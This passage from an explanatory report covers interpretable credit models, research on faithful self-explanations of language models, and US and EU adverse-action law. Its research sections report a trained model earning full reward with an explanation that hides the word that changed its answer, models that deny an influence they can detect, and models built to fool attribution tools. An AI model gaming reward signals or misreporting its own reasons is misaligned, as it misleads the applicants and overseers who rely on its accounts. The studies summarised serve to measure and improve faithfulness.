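If a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, the organization could use the explanation as its model and discard the black box. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases. One that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

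Even when an explanation's predictions closely match a system's, the two may use different features. US courts use a secret formula called COMPAS to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica built a simple approximation of it that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

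This argument is strongest against methods like LIME, which fit a second model. Baseline Shapley values are calculated directly from the credit model's scores, so there is no second model whose predictions could differ. They can still mislead, but for reasons that also apply to simpler models.

Rudin also points out that complicated models leave more room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. On data from a Florida county, three rules did about as well as COMPAS. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences.

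### Models that people can read

A scorecard is readable because it has few features and whole-number points. Programs can now choose both from data. Rudin describes a search for the model that minimizes

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

where λ is the accuracy the developer would give up to remove one term. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a term only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A related program produced a five-term scorecard for reoffending in which every term adds or subtracts one point. A score of 1 means a 50% risk, and each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so a score of 2 means 73%.

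Additive models replace the points with curves. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe one type, the explainable boosting machine, which computes

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each f is a curve for one feature. The curve for utilization might be flat up to 30% and then rise. To build the curves, the program takes each feature in turn, fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It may go through the features thousands of times, but it still produces only one curve per feature. The lender can print the curves and read off how much each feature added to an applicant's score.

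The model can also include a grid for a pair of features. In the invented credit model, the grid for history length and utilization would have 4 points in the cell for a short history and high utilization, and 0 in the other three cells.

A monotonic constraint, discussed earlier, requires predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increases. Suppose 18% of 300 past borrowers with three late payments defaulted, but only 14% of 100 borrowers with four. An unconstrained model may predict lower risk after a fourth late payment, while a constrained one can give both groups the combined rate of 17%. Developers can impose the same constraint on a model made of hundreds of trees. The direction of the input's effect is then predictable, but the model is still too long to read.

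### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for most tabular data with meaningful features. In her work on electrical failures in New York, different algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the models helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

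Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, found a larger gap using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with a default rate of 15.2% within a year. Logistic regression reached an AUC (the same measure as the AUROC described earlier) of 0.734, and a neural network reached 0.792. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, logistic regression ranked the pair wrongly 26.6% of the time and the neural network 20.8%.

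Alcarva considers this gap small and calls an interpretable model the "prudent default" where rules require interpretability. Many lenders would not consider the gap small. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues found gains of 3 to 5 AUC points for ensembles, which combine many models. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

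However, logistic regression was the only interpretable model in Alcarva's study, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy an additive model would lose. AUC also only measures how well a model ranks applicants. Logistic regression's Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, was 0.162. Predicting 15.2% for every applicant would give a better score, about 0.129, so the model's probabilities look unreliable even though its ranking is useful.

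The study also unintentionally shows an advantage of readable models. Its logistic regression gives a weight of 0.36 to membership of a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic group, although the paper states elsewhere that the model did not use group features. Readers can notice this contradiction because they can check the model's list of weights.

Schwartz and colleagues report that more flexible interpretable models performed comparably to XGBoost. They trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans and used SHAP to pick out its ten most important features, 88.5% fewer than the full set. They then used those ten to train an explainable boosting machine and a logistic regression. The regression also had extra yes-or-no features, such as whether an applicant has both a short history and high utilization. SHAP only helped choose the features, so its errors could reduce accuracy but could not make the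 final models' explanations unfaithful.

These results come from different lenders' data, and Alcarva's data included signals such as app logins and psychometric tests, which may favour flexible models. On this evidence, plain logistic regression can have an AUC several points lower than that of flexible models, and additive models may close most of that gap. Rudin proposes that organizations introducing black boxes should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would show how much accuracy, if any, each lender gains from its black box. She also suggests a stricter rule, which might cover credit scoring, banning a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

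A lender could also combine a readable model with a nonlinear one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* adds a nonlinear correction to a logistic regression as a separate term. The correction's weight depends on how uncertain the logistic regression's prediction is for that applicant. But if the correction turns an approval into a refusal, the logistic regression does not explain the refusal.

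### What a readable model leaves open

A readable model shows exactly what the lender computed, but the lender still has to choose which parts to report as reasons. The invented credit model fits on one line, yet the main reasons for its decision changed with the reference profile. Similarly, a grid can show the joint effect of two features, but the lender must still decide how to divide that effect between them. The lender should record these choices.

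Building an interpretable model also takes expertise and computing time, and companies that sell secret models have little reason to build one. Rudin argues that in serious decisions the effort is worth making to avoid a flawed model. But a lender who wants to use letters and other free text must first turn them into defined features.

### Rewarding a model for naming influences

Nobody knows a language model's true reasons, so developers cannot simply show it examples of faithful explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses constructed explanations that are more likely to be judged faithful, but are not known to be faithful. Cheah and colleagues avoid this problem by using the input-change test as a training signal.

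The researchers insert a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, into a question and record whether the model's answer changes. The model then writes 16 explanations of its answer to the altered question. An explanation gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Training makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If the insertion changed the answer and four of the 16 explanations mention it, the average is 0.25, so those four become more likely and the other 12 less likely. Half the insertions in the training data change the answer, so a model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, gets only half the possible reward.

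The table shows the correlation between influence and mention when Cheah and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same type of insertion. The new datasets contain types of questions that were not in the training data.

| Insertion | Model | Familiar datasets, before | Familiar datasets, after | New datasets, before | New datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
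| Random word | Qwen3 8B | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Opinion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Opinion | Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The gains on familiar datasets are large, but on new datasets, only the training on opinions led to scores well above zero. This may be because the opinions use a small set of stock phrases that are easy to recognize.

Training on one type of insertion hardly helped with the other. The paper's text gives a score of 0.178 for Llama trained on random words and tested on opinions, but its results table gives only 0.057 for that case and 0.178 for the reverse. A lender therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose a teacher's opinion would also disclose the influence of a postcode.

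Models can learn to detect an influence on their answers without learning to disclose it in their explanations. Cheah and colleagues trained Qwen only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed its answer, and its replies then had a 0.55 correlation with the truth. But when models trained this way had to explain their answers, they often wrote that the word had made no difference.

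### Matching the words behind the answer

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, compare the words that drive an answer with the words that drive its explanation. They use LIME to estimate how much each word of the question contributed to the answer, and then how much each contributed to the text of the explanation. The score measures how well the two rankings agree:

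score = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (m × (m² − 1))

where m is the number of words. Suppose the words "postcode", "debt", "income" and "inquiries" rank first to fourth for a refusal. For the explanation, "debt", "income" and "inquiries" rank first to third, and "postcode" comes last. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 1, so their squares add up to 12 and the score is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. Identical rankings would score 1.

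For each question, the model wrote five explanations, and the researchers trained it to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. On common-sense questions, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and the average for its worst explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.08. Its accuracy barely changed. When the researchers trained it on only the best explanations, the average score fell to 0.11.

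The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, but the improved scores are still far below 1. In a check on Qwen2.5 7B, the score for the worst explanations rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Readers would not have noticed the improvement, since three annotators rated the plausibility of a sample of explanations at 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

### What the training changes

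A higher score could mean that the explanations fit the answers better, that the answers have changed, or that the model has learned to satisfy the test. Admoni and colleagues tried to separate the first two by pairing the original model's answers with the trained model's explanations. For Llama 3.1 8B, this preserved most of the gain, with the average rising from 0.182 to 0.202, compared with 0.206 when the trained model produced both. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the average rose only from 0.225 to 0.227, compared with 0.247 when the trained model produced both, so most of the gain depended on using the trained model for the answers too. A lender that trained its decision model this way would have to retest the model's decisions.

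Cheah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem. They recorded which insertions were influential before training and did not update the records as the model changed. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model's decisions changing to fit the old records.

An explanation can also earn the reward without giving the reason for the answer. One question asked what Remy, who was in a hurry to give directions, would want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made the model change its choice. After training, a model earned the full reward for writing that Remy would not worry about directions "organized in a tutorially fashion", even though it did not say that the word had changed its answer.

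The gains Admoni and colleagues report mostly disappear when a different attribution method is used for scoring. LIME and a method called integrated gradients agreed on the best of five explanations only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance. A model trained to score well with one method may therefore look no more faithful when scored with another.

### Checking explanations against activations

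In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) look for the contents of an explanation inside the model. Some of their questions take two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. If a model answers Sweden and explains that Ingmar Bergman directed the film, the check works as follows:

1. A second language model extracts the linking concept from the explanation, in this case Ingmar Bergman.
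2. The researchers take activations from the part of the model where earlier work had found such linking concepts, and use a tool that translates them into words.
3. The explanation counts as faithful if the concept appears in at least one of the translations.

When Gemma 2 27B answered correctly, 68.8% of its explanations passed, compared with 48.4% for the 2-billion-parameter version. A pass shows that the model represented Bergman internally, but not that its answer depended on him. An explanation could fail because the model linked the film directly to the country, or because the translation tool missed the concept.

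Bhan and colleagues use a stronger test for models that sort news articles and legal documents into categories. They use labelled texts to isolate the pattern of activations for a concept, much as Lindsey did for injected concepts. They then remove this pattern from the model's activations with increasing strength and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. An explanation's score is the share of the concepts it mentions whose removal affects that probability. On correctly classified legal documents, three Gemma models averaged 53% to 59% and Mistral 7B averaged 95%.

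This score penalizes false reasons but not missing ones. If a model's explanation of a refusal mentioned only the applicant's recent inquiries, the explanation would score 100% as long as those inquiries had some effect, even if the postcode had mattered far more. Input-change tests are still needed to find such omissions.

The researchers also trained a simple detector to recognize unfaithful explanations from the activations. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful explanations it finds with the share of the cases it flags that are in fact unfaithful, was between 61% and 75%. That is too low for screening refusal letters without further checks. When the researchers modified the activations by adding a pattern associated with faithfulness, 9% to 11% of unfaithful explanations became faithful. These figures do not count any faithful explanations that the change may have made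 unfaithful.

### Training a model to describe its own activations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* uses experiments on a model as training data. In one type of experiment, researchers ran Qwen3 8B on a phrase such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of Qwen to predict the results. In another type, the copy had to predict what would happen if the researchers removed a hint from a question.

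| Model making the prediction about Qwen3 8B | Replaced activations, exactly right | Removed hint, exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3 8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training only a copy leaves the deciding model's decisions unchanged. But the copy learns to predict the results of particular experiments, and it may be wrong about a new kind of influence. The paper advises checking the copy's descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. A lender could use the descriptions to decide which changes to a file to test.

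### Guarantees and costs

| Approach | What it guarantees | Where it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable credit model | The lender can state the whole computation for every applicant | Tables of defined features | Expert time and possibly some accuracy |
| Training to explain faithfully | Nothing about any single explanation, though the average may improve | Language models that the developer can retrain | Computing time and new tests of the decisions |
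| Checking activations | Nothing certain, but some evidence that a stated reason was present or had an effect | Language models whose activations the tester can read | Specialist work, a second model and, for some tests, labelled examples of each concept |

Computing time is not the main obstacle to training small models. Cheah and colleagues trained each model in about 60 hours on one graphics card. Admoni and colleagues chose LIME partly because a more rigorous method based on Shapley values would have taken over four minutes per example.

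Lenders who need evidence from letters and bank statements could have a language model extract figures, such as monthly income, and pass them to an additive model that makes the decision. The language model might still misread a payslip, but the applicant can check an income figure against the payslip much more easily than anyone can check a language model's reasons.

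## What United States credit law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles refused applicants to reasons. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, religion, age and other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, maintains the detailed rules, known as Regulation B, and publishes official comments on how to interpret them. The rules on notices are in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*.

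### What triggers a notice

A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers. Refusing the application is an adverse action. Closing an existing account or worsening its terms is also an adverse action, unless the lender makes the same change to all or nearly all accounts of that type. The lender must also send a notice within 30 days of taking adverse action on an existing account.

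If the lender makes a different offer, such as a smaller loan, and the applicant doesn't accept it, the lender must send a notice within 90 days of the offer. An applicant who accepts the smaller loan gets no such notice, and so may never learn why the lender refused the full amount.

A lender can trigger the duty without formally refusing anyone. If someone asks about a mortgage and the lender replies that it would not approve one because of the person's past bankruptcy, that reply counts as denying an application. The same presumably applies when a lender's chatbot gives that answer.

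When an application lacks information that the applicant could supply, the lender can either ask for it or refuse the application as incomplete. It can give incompleteness as the reason only if it has too little information to make a decision. If it has enough and refuses, it must give its specific reasons. A lender should therefore check any refusal that a language model attributes to a missing document.

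Some applicants have weaker rights. A business with revenues above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications the previous year can give its decisions and reasons orally.

### Reasons at once or on request

The notice to a consumer must state the decision, identify the lender and its federal regulator, and include a standard paragraph about discrimination. The lender can either give its reasons or tell applicants that they have a right to them. If it does not give the reasons at once, applicants have 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer.

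These periods can add up to 120 days. If a lender receives a complete application on 1 March, it could refuse on 31 March without giving reasons, the applicant could ask for them on 30 May, and the lender could answer on 29 June.

By then the lender may have retrained its model, but its answer must still describe the decision it made in March. The lender therefore needs to keep the applicant's file and either the old model or the attributions it computed at the time.

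### Factors the lender actually scored

A lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Under the official comments, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender used a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored and cannot leave out any that was a principal reason.

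The lender must name such a factor even if the applicant will not see how it relates to repaying a loan. The comments give the age of the applicant's car as an example. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor affected the decision. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comments discourage giving more than four reasons but set no fixed number.

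Many lenders make decisions in stages, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and the officer refuses the application after further review, the reasons must come from both stages.

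A lender that automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy must give the bankruptcy as the reason in its notice to the applicant. If the lender refuses the application before the credit model scores it, the notice must not give any other reason, even if the applicant's score would also have been too low.

### Two ways of choosing the principal reasons

Both example methods in the comments compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. A lender can also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either example.

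Both examples assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. The invented credit model does not quite fit this assumption, because a short history and high utilization have a joint effect. The lender could treat the combination as one factor, as the table does. The table assumes that 10% of all applicants have the combination, 20% have a delinquency and 20% have many inquiries. A higher score means higher risk in this model, so the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant is furthest above the average.

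| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, people who barely passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history with high utilization | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Many inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The highest score this lender approves is 5.5, and everyone with that score has both a delinquency and many inquiries. The applicant differs from them only in having both a short history and high utilization. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, that combination still ranks first, but the delinquency and the inquiries also count.

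If the lender splits the combined effect evenly between history and utilization, each gets a difference of 1.8 in the comparison with all applicants. Both then rank below the delinquency (2.4) and the inquiries (2), which are also the top two reasons on the earlier example's notice based on Shapley values. The choice to split a joint effect therefore determines which reason comes first, but Shanklin and colleagues also concluded that the comments do not settle whether a lender should split it.

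### Five letters to the same applicant

The table applies these rules to five possible letters to the applicant with all four problems.

| Reasons in the letter | Does it meet the requirements? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our minimum score." | No. The regulation specifically rules this out. |
| "Information in your credit report." | No. The lender must name what it found in the report. |
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." | No. The model has no income feature. |
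| "Past delinquency; number of recent inquiries." | Doubtful. Both are accurate, but the letter may omit a principal reason. |
| "Past delinquency; number of recent inquiries; use of available credit; length of credit history." | Yes. It names every factor that raised the score. |

The letter about income is the worst of these for the applicant, because it is specific enough to act on.

The lender could defend the letter that gives two reasons by showing that it compared the applicant with all applicants and split the joint effect evenly. But the combination the letter left out added more points than either reason it gave. Listing all four avoids this dispute, though a lender whose model has hundreds of features usually cannot do this.

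Even the fifth letter does not tell the applicant that paying down the card balance would be enough for approval. The rules on reasons do not require the lender to say what would reverse the decision.

### The reasons behind a credit score

Applicants may also get a second list of reasons under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). If a lender refuses someone at least partly because of information in a credit report, it must disclose that it used the report. If it also used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers that use such reports, but according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025), its definition of adverse action applies only to consumers and not to business transactions.

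The key factors in a credit score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing an application. Suppose a lender buys a score from a credit bureau and uses it in its own model, along with the applicant's income and the size of the loan. The key factors might be high card balances and a recently opened account, because those lowered the bureau's score. But the lender may have refused the application mainly because the loan was too large for the applicant's income. Under the official comments, listing the key factors does not satisfy ECOA's duty to give the reasons for the refusal.

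The FCRA's definition of key factors requires them to be listed in order of their effect on the score, while the official comments on ECOA notices do not require any order. Measuring a factor's effect still requires comparing its value with some other value, so the company that produces the score must choose a reference profile, as a lender must.

### How close this comes to a duty of faithfulness

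The rules come close to requiring faithful explanations. A lender must accurately describe the factors it scored. It must also include every principal reason, so a letter that is accurate but omits the main factor breaks the rules. The lender must disclose even an unexpected factor, such as the age of a car, so it may not replace a true reason with a more plausible one.

A lender must state which factors mattered but need not say how they mattered. In an earlier example, a model refused an applicant whom it would have approved on a lower income. A lender using that model could correctly give "income" as a reason, but nearly every reader would assume the income was too low. If the lender wrote that the income was too low, the notice would be inaccurate. A cautious lender therefore has a reason to write less, even though the applicant would benefit from knowing whether a factor was too high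 or too low.

The rules also let the lender decide how to establish that its reasons are accurate. They do not require it to change the listed factors and rerun the model, or to compare several attribution methods. But using a well-known tool does not by itself meet the accuracy requirement. LIME, for example, did poorly in the tests on refused credit card applicants, so a lender that applied it carefully to a complex model could still send many inaccurate notices.

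Language models that decide on loans are harder to fit into the rules. The comments treat a system as a scoring system only if it meets certain statistical standards and the lender has validated it on its own data. Any other system is judgmental. A general-purpose language model that reads an applicant's file and writes "refuse" would probably be judgmental unless the lender had validated it in this way. But the reasons given under a judgmental system must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", and no person makes the decision when a model decides on the loan.

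The general accuracy requirement applies to both types of system, so the lender still has to know which factors the language model considered. The tests on synthetic loan applications showed that the model's own explanation is weak evidence of this. A lender that lets a language model guess a credit model's reasons is in an even worse position. If the guesses were as poor as those in Geng and colleagues' test, most of the lender's letters would omit principal reasons.

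### The circulars that the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB has twice explained how these rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it warned that lenders could not excuse noncompliance by claiming that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it concluded that lenders could not rely on the checklist of common reasons on its sample forms if those were not the specific, accurate reasons for the decision.

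The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau gave general reasons for withdrawing the whole group: it now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, it was cutting back its enforcement, and lenders had no strong interest in keeping guidance that did not bind them. The bureau did not claim that either circular had misread the law, and it said the withdrawal was not necessarily final.

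The circulars had only interpreted the rules, and Circular 2023-03 stated that it imposed no legal requirements. ECOA and Regulation B are still in force. Several of the circulars' main points also appear in the regulation's official text or comments, as the table shows.

| Point in the circulars | Is it still in the regulation or its comments? |
|---|---|
| Ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough if it is not the real one | Yes, in the comments on the sample forms |
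| A lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references" | Yes, in the same comments |
| A lender must disclose a factor even if it surprises the applicant | Yes |
| A complex model is no excuse | Not in those words, but there is no exception for complex models |
| If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason | No, but it follows from the requirement of accuracy |
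| "Purchasing history" is probably too vague when a lender cuts a credit limit because of where someone shops | No, and a lender could dispute it |

In the last example, Circular 2023-03 would probably have required the lender to name the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. Lenders and applicants no longer have that guidance. Regulation B requires specific reasons but doesn't define how specific they must be for this kind of data, so a court might have to decide.

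The larger change may be in enforcement. The CFPB announced that it would reduce its enforcement to what the law strictly requires and would not prioritize cases against lenders that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators and state attorneys general can still act, and applicants can sue under ECOA. But an applicant sees only the letter and may have little reason to suspect a mistake unless the letter contradicts something in the file.

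### Notices after the end of disparate-impact liability

For decades, a lender could break Regulation B without intending to discriminate. It could be liable for disparate impact if a neutral rule, such as a minimum loan size, put a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender could not justify the rule. The CFPB removed this liability in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April. The agency argued that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race, and that the Act contains no language about the effects of a lender's practices, unlike the employment and housing laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims.

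The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional reports from the 1970s that referred to the effects of lending practices. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. Many opponents argued that disparate-impact liability was important for detecting discrimination as lenders adopted more complex technology. The Supreme Court has not decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims.

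The rule does not change the duty to give reasons. It amends the sections on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and lenders' tests of their own practices, along with some of the comments, but not § 1002.9, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* or the sample forms. The CFPB also states that the rule creates no new or revised disclosure requirements.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued to overturn the rule in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, so it took effect on 21 July. Both sides are due to finish filing their arguments on 12 January 2027.

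Notices can still provide evidence of intentional discrimination, which remains illegal. A lender might state a prohibited reason, such as that the applicant's income comes from public assistance. It might also state a reason that doesn't match the applicant's file, such as a delinquency that never happened. That could be a clerical error or an attempt to hide the real reason. Investigators can also compare notices and files to see whether a lender refuses women for having many recent credit inquiries but approves men with the same number and otherwise similar files. The notices would show which factor the lender treated differently.

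The rule still prohibits proxies, which are neutral criteria that a lender designs or applies in order to favour or disadvantage a protected group. If one of the reasons in a notice is the type of shop an applicant uses, an investigator could ask why the lender considers it. Before the 2026 rule, evidence that the factor disadvantaged a protected group without good justification could have been enough to show a violation of Regulation B. Now the investigator would need evidence of intent. For home loans, a claim based on a factor's effects may still be possible under the Fair Housing Act.

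Notices are a poor way to find subtler discrimination. A factor that slightly lowers the scores of thousands of people may never be among the four main reasons on anyone's notice. Notices also would not expose a model built to fool attribution tools, like the models Slack and colleagues built. Finding such effects requires comparing decisions across many applications.

### What bank examiners look for

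Bank examiners can check whether a bank's stated reasons are accurate more easily than applicants can, because examiners can ask to see the model and its records. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The OCC announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the term the agency now uses for AI in general, following an executive order.

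According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the OCC's framework covers credit decisions among other uses. It supplements existing practices for managing risk and compliance and sets no new supervisory expectations. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk and should match their scrutiny to the importance of each use. A bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. On that basis, a simple model that refuses mortgages without human review could deserve more attention than an advanced language model that summarizes meetings.

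Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that the framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that deny credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). A bank that sends unclear reasons breaks Regulation B whatever the framework contains. But the criticism still matters, because the CFPB has cut back its enforcement and few people outside a bank can test its model. If examiners do not compare the reasons in letters with what the model computed, probably no one else will.

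### Colorado's additional duties

From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is due to impose further duties on lenders that use automated systems to make decisions about people in the state. The law covers important decisions in lending and other areas when a system's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor in it. It would clearly apply to a credit score that determines whether an applicant gets a loan, but generally not to software that only helps staff draft letters.

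The lender must tell people in advance that it uses such a system, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the decision goes against an applicant, the lender has 30 days to provide three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- a simple way to ask for more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used
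- an explanation of the applicant's rights to correct data and to have a person review the decision

This differs from the explanation ECOA requires. The applicant learns that a certain system scored the application and what types of data it used, but the state law does not explicitly require the lender to say which factors counted most against the applicant. The state's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 clarifying what lenders must disclose, including how they should describe the system's role.

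Lenders have only a narrow exemption. A notice that meets the federal requirements also satisfies Colorado's, but only if it contains everything Colorado requires. The usual list of principal reasons would therefore not be enough by itself, but the lender can add the missing information to its federal letter instead of sending a second one. The exemption for insurers is broader. Those subject to Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as complying with this law in their insurance business.

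Colorado's duty can also arise when the lender has no federal notice to add to. ECOA does not require an adverse action notice when an applicant accepts a counteroffer on worse terms. In Colorado, terms much worse than those the lender offers to similar people can count as an adverse outcome if they are likely to limit the person's access to credit. The lender would then seem to need to send a separate notice.

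The exemption does not cover the rights to correction and human review. An applicant who asks must get instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data and, as far as is "commercially reasonable", a chance to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also look at the underlying evidence and cannot simply defer to the system.

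The right to review could matter a great deal to the applicant in the invented model. Correcting a mistaken delinquency would not be enough to get the loan, and the law does not require lenders to correct scores or predictions. But a reviewer who sees that the applicant is just above the cut-off after the correction, and that high utilization is raising the score, could approve the loan or explain what to change.

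The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken this right, especially for small loans on which a lender earns little. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so applicants cannot sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a lender 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the lender broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the law in its first budget year, based on an estimated need for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

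## What European and British law requires

In Europe, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, which covers phone contracts and job applications as well as loans. The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds controllers, the organizations that decide why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask a controller whether it makes such decisions about them. If it does, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.

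### Decisions that a computer makes alone

According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), a French law of 1978 barred courts from assessing people's behaviour solely by automated processing, and an EU directive generalized the rule in 1995.

Article 22 applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A chatbot's answer to a general question would rarely affect anyone that much, so the user usually has no right to reasons under these articles.

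A decision can count as solely automated even if an employee handled the file. Rijo quotes guidelines in which EU data protection authorities required meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". A decision is therefore still solely automated if a loan officer confirms every refusal the credit model recommends. If the officer reads each file and sometimes overrules the model, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, and the applicant then loses the guaranteed right to information about the model's logic, even if the score strongly influenced the decision.

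The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A controller can make solely automated decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. It generally cannot base such decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

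The GDPR's preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but Article 22 does not. Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR contained such a right.

### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

Many lenders buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who makes the lending decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in case C-634/21 concerned a woman, OQ, to whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

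On SCHUFA's view, neither the agency nor the lender would have had to explain the score, because the agency would have made no decision and a lender generally does not know how an agency calculates its scores. The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection". To close this gap, the Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

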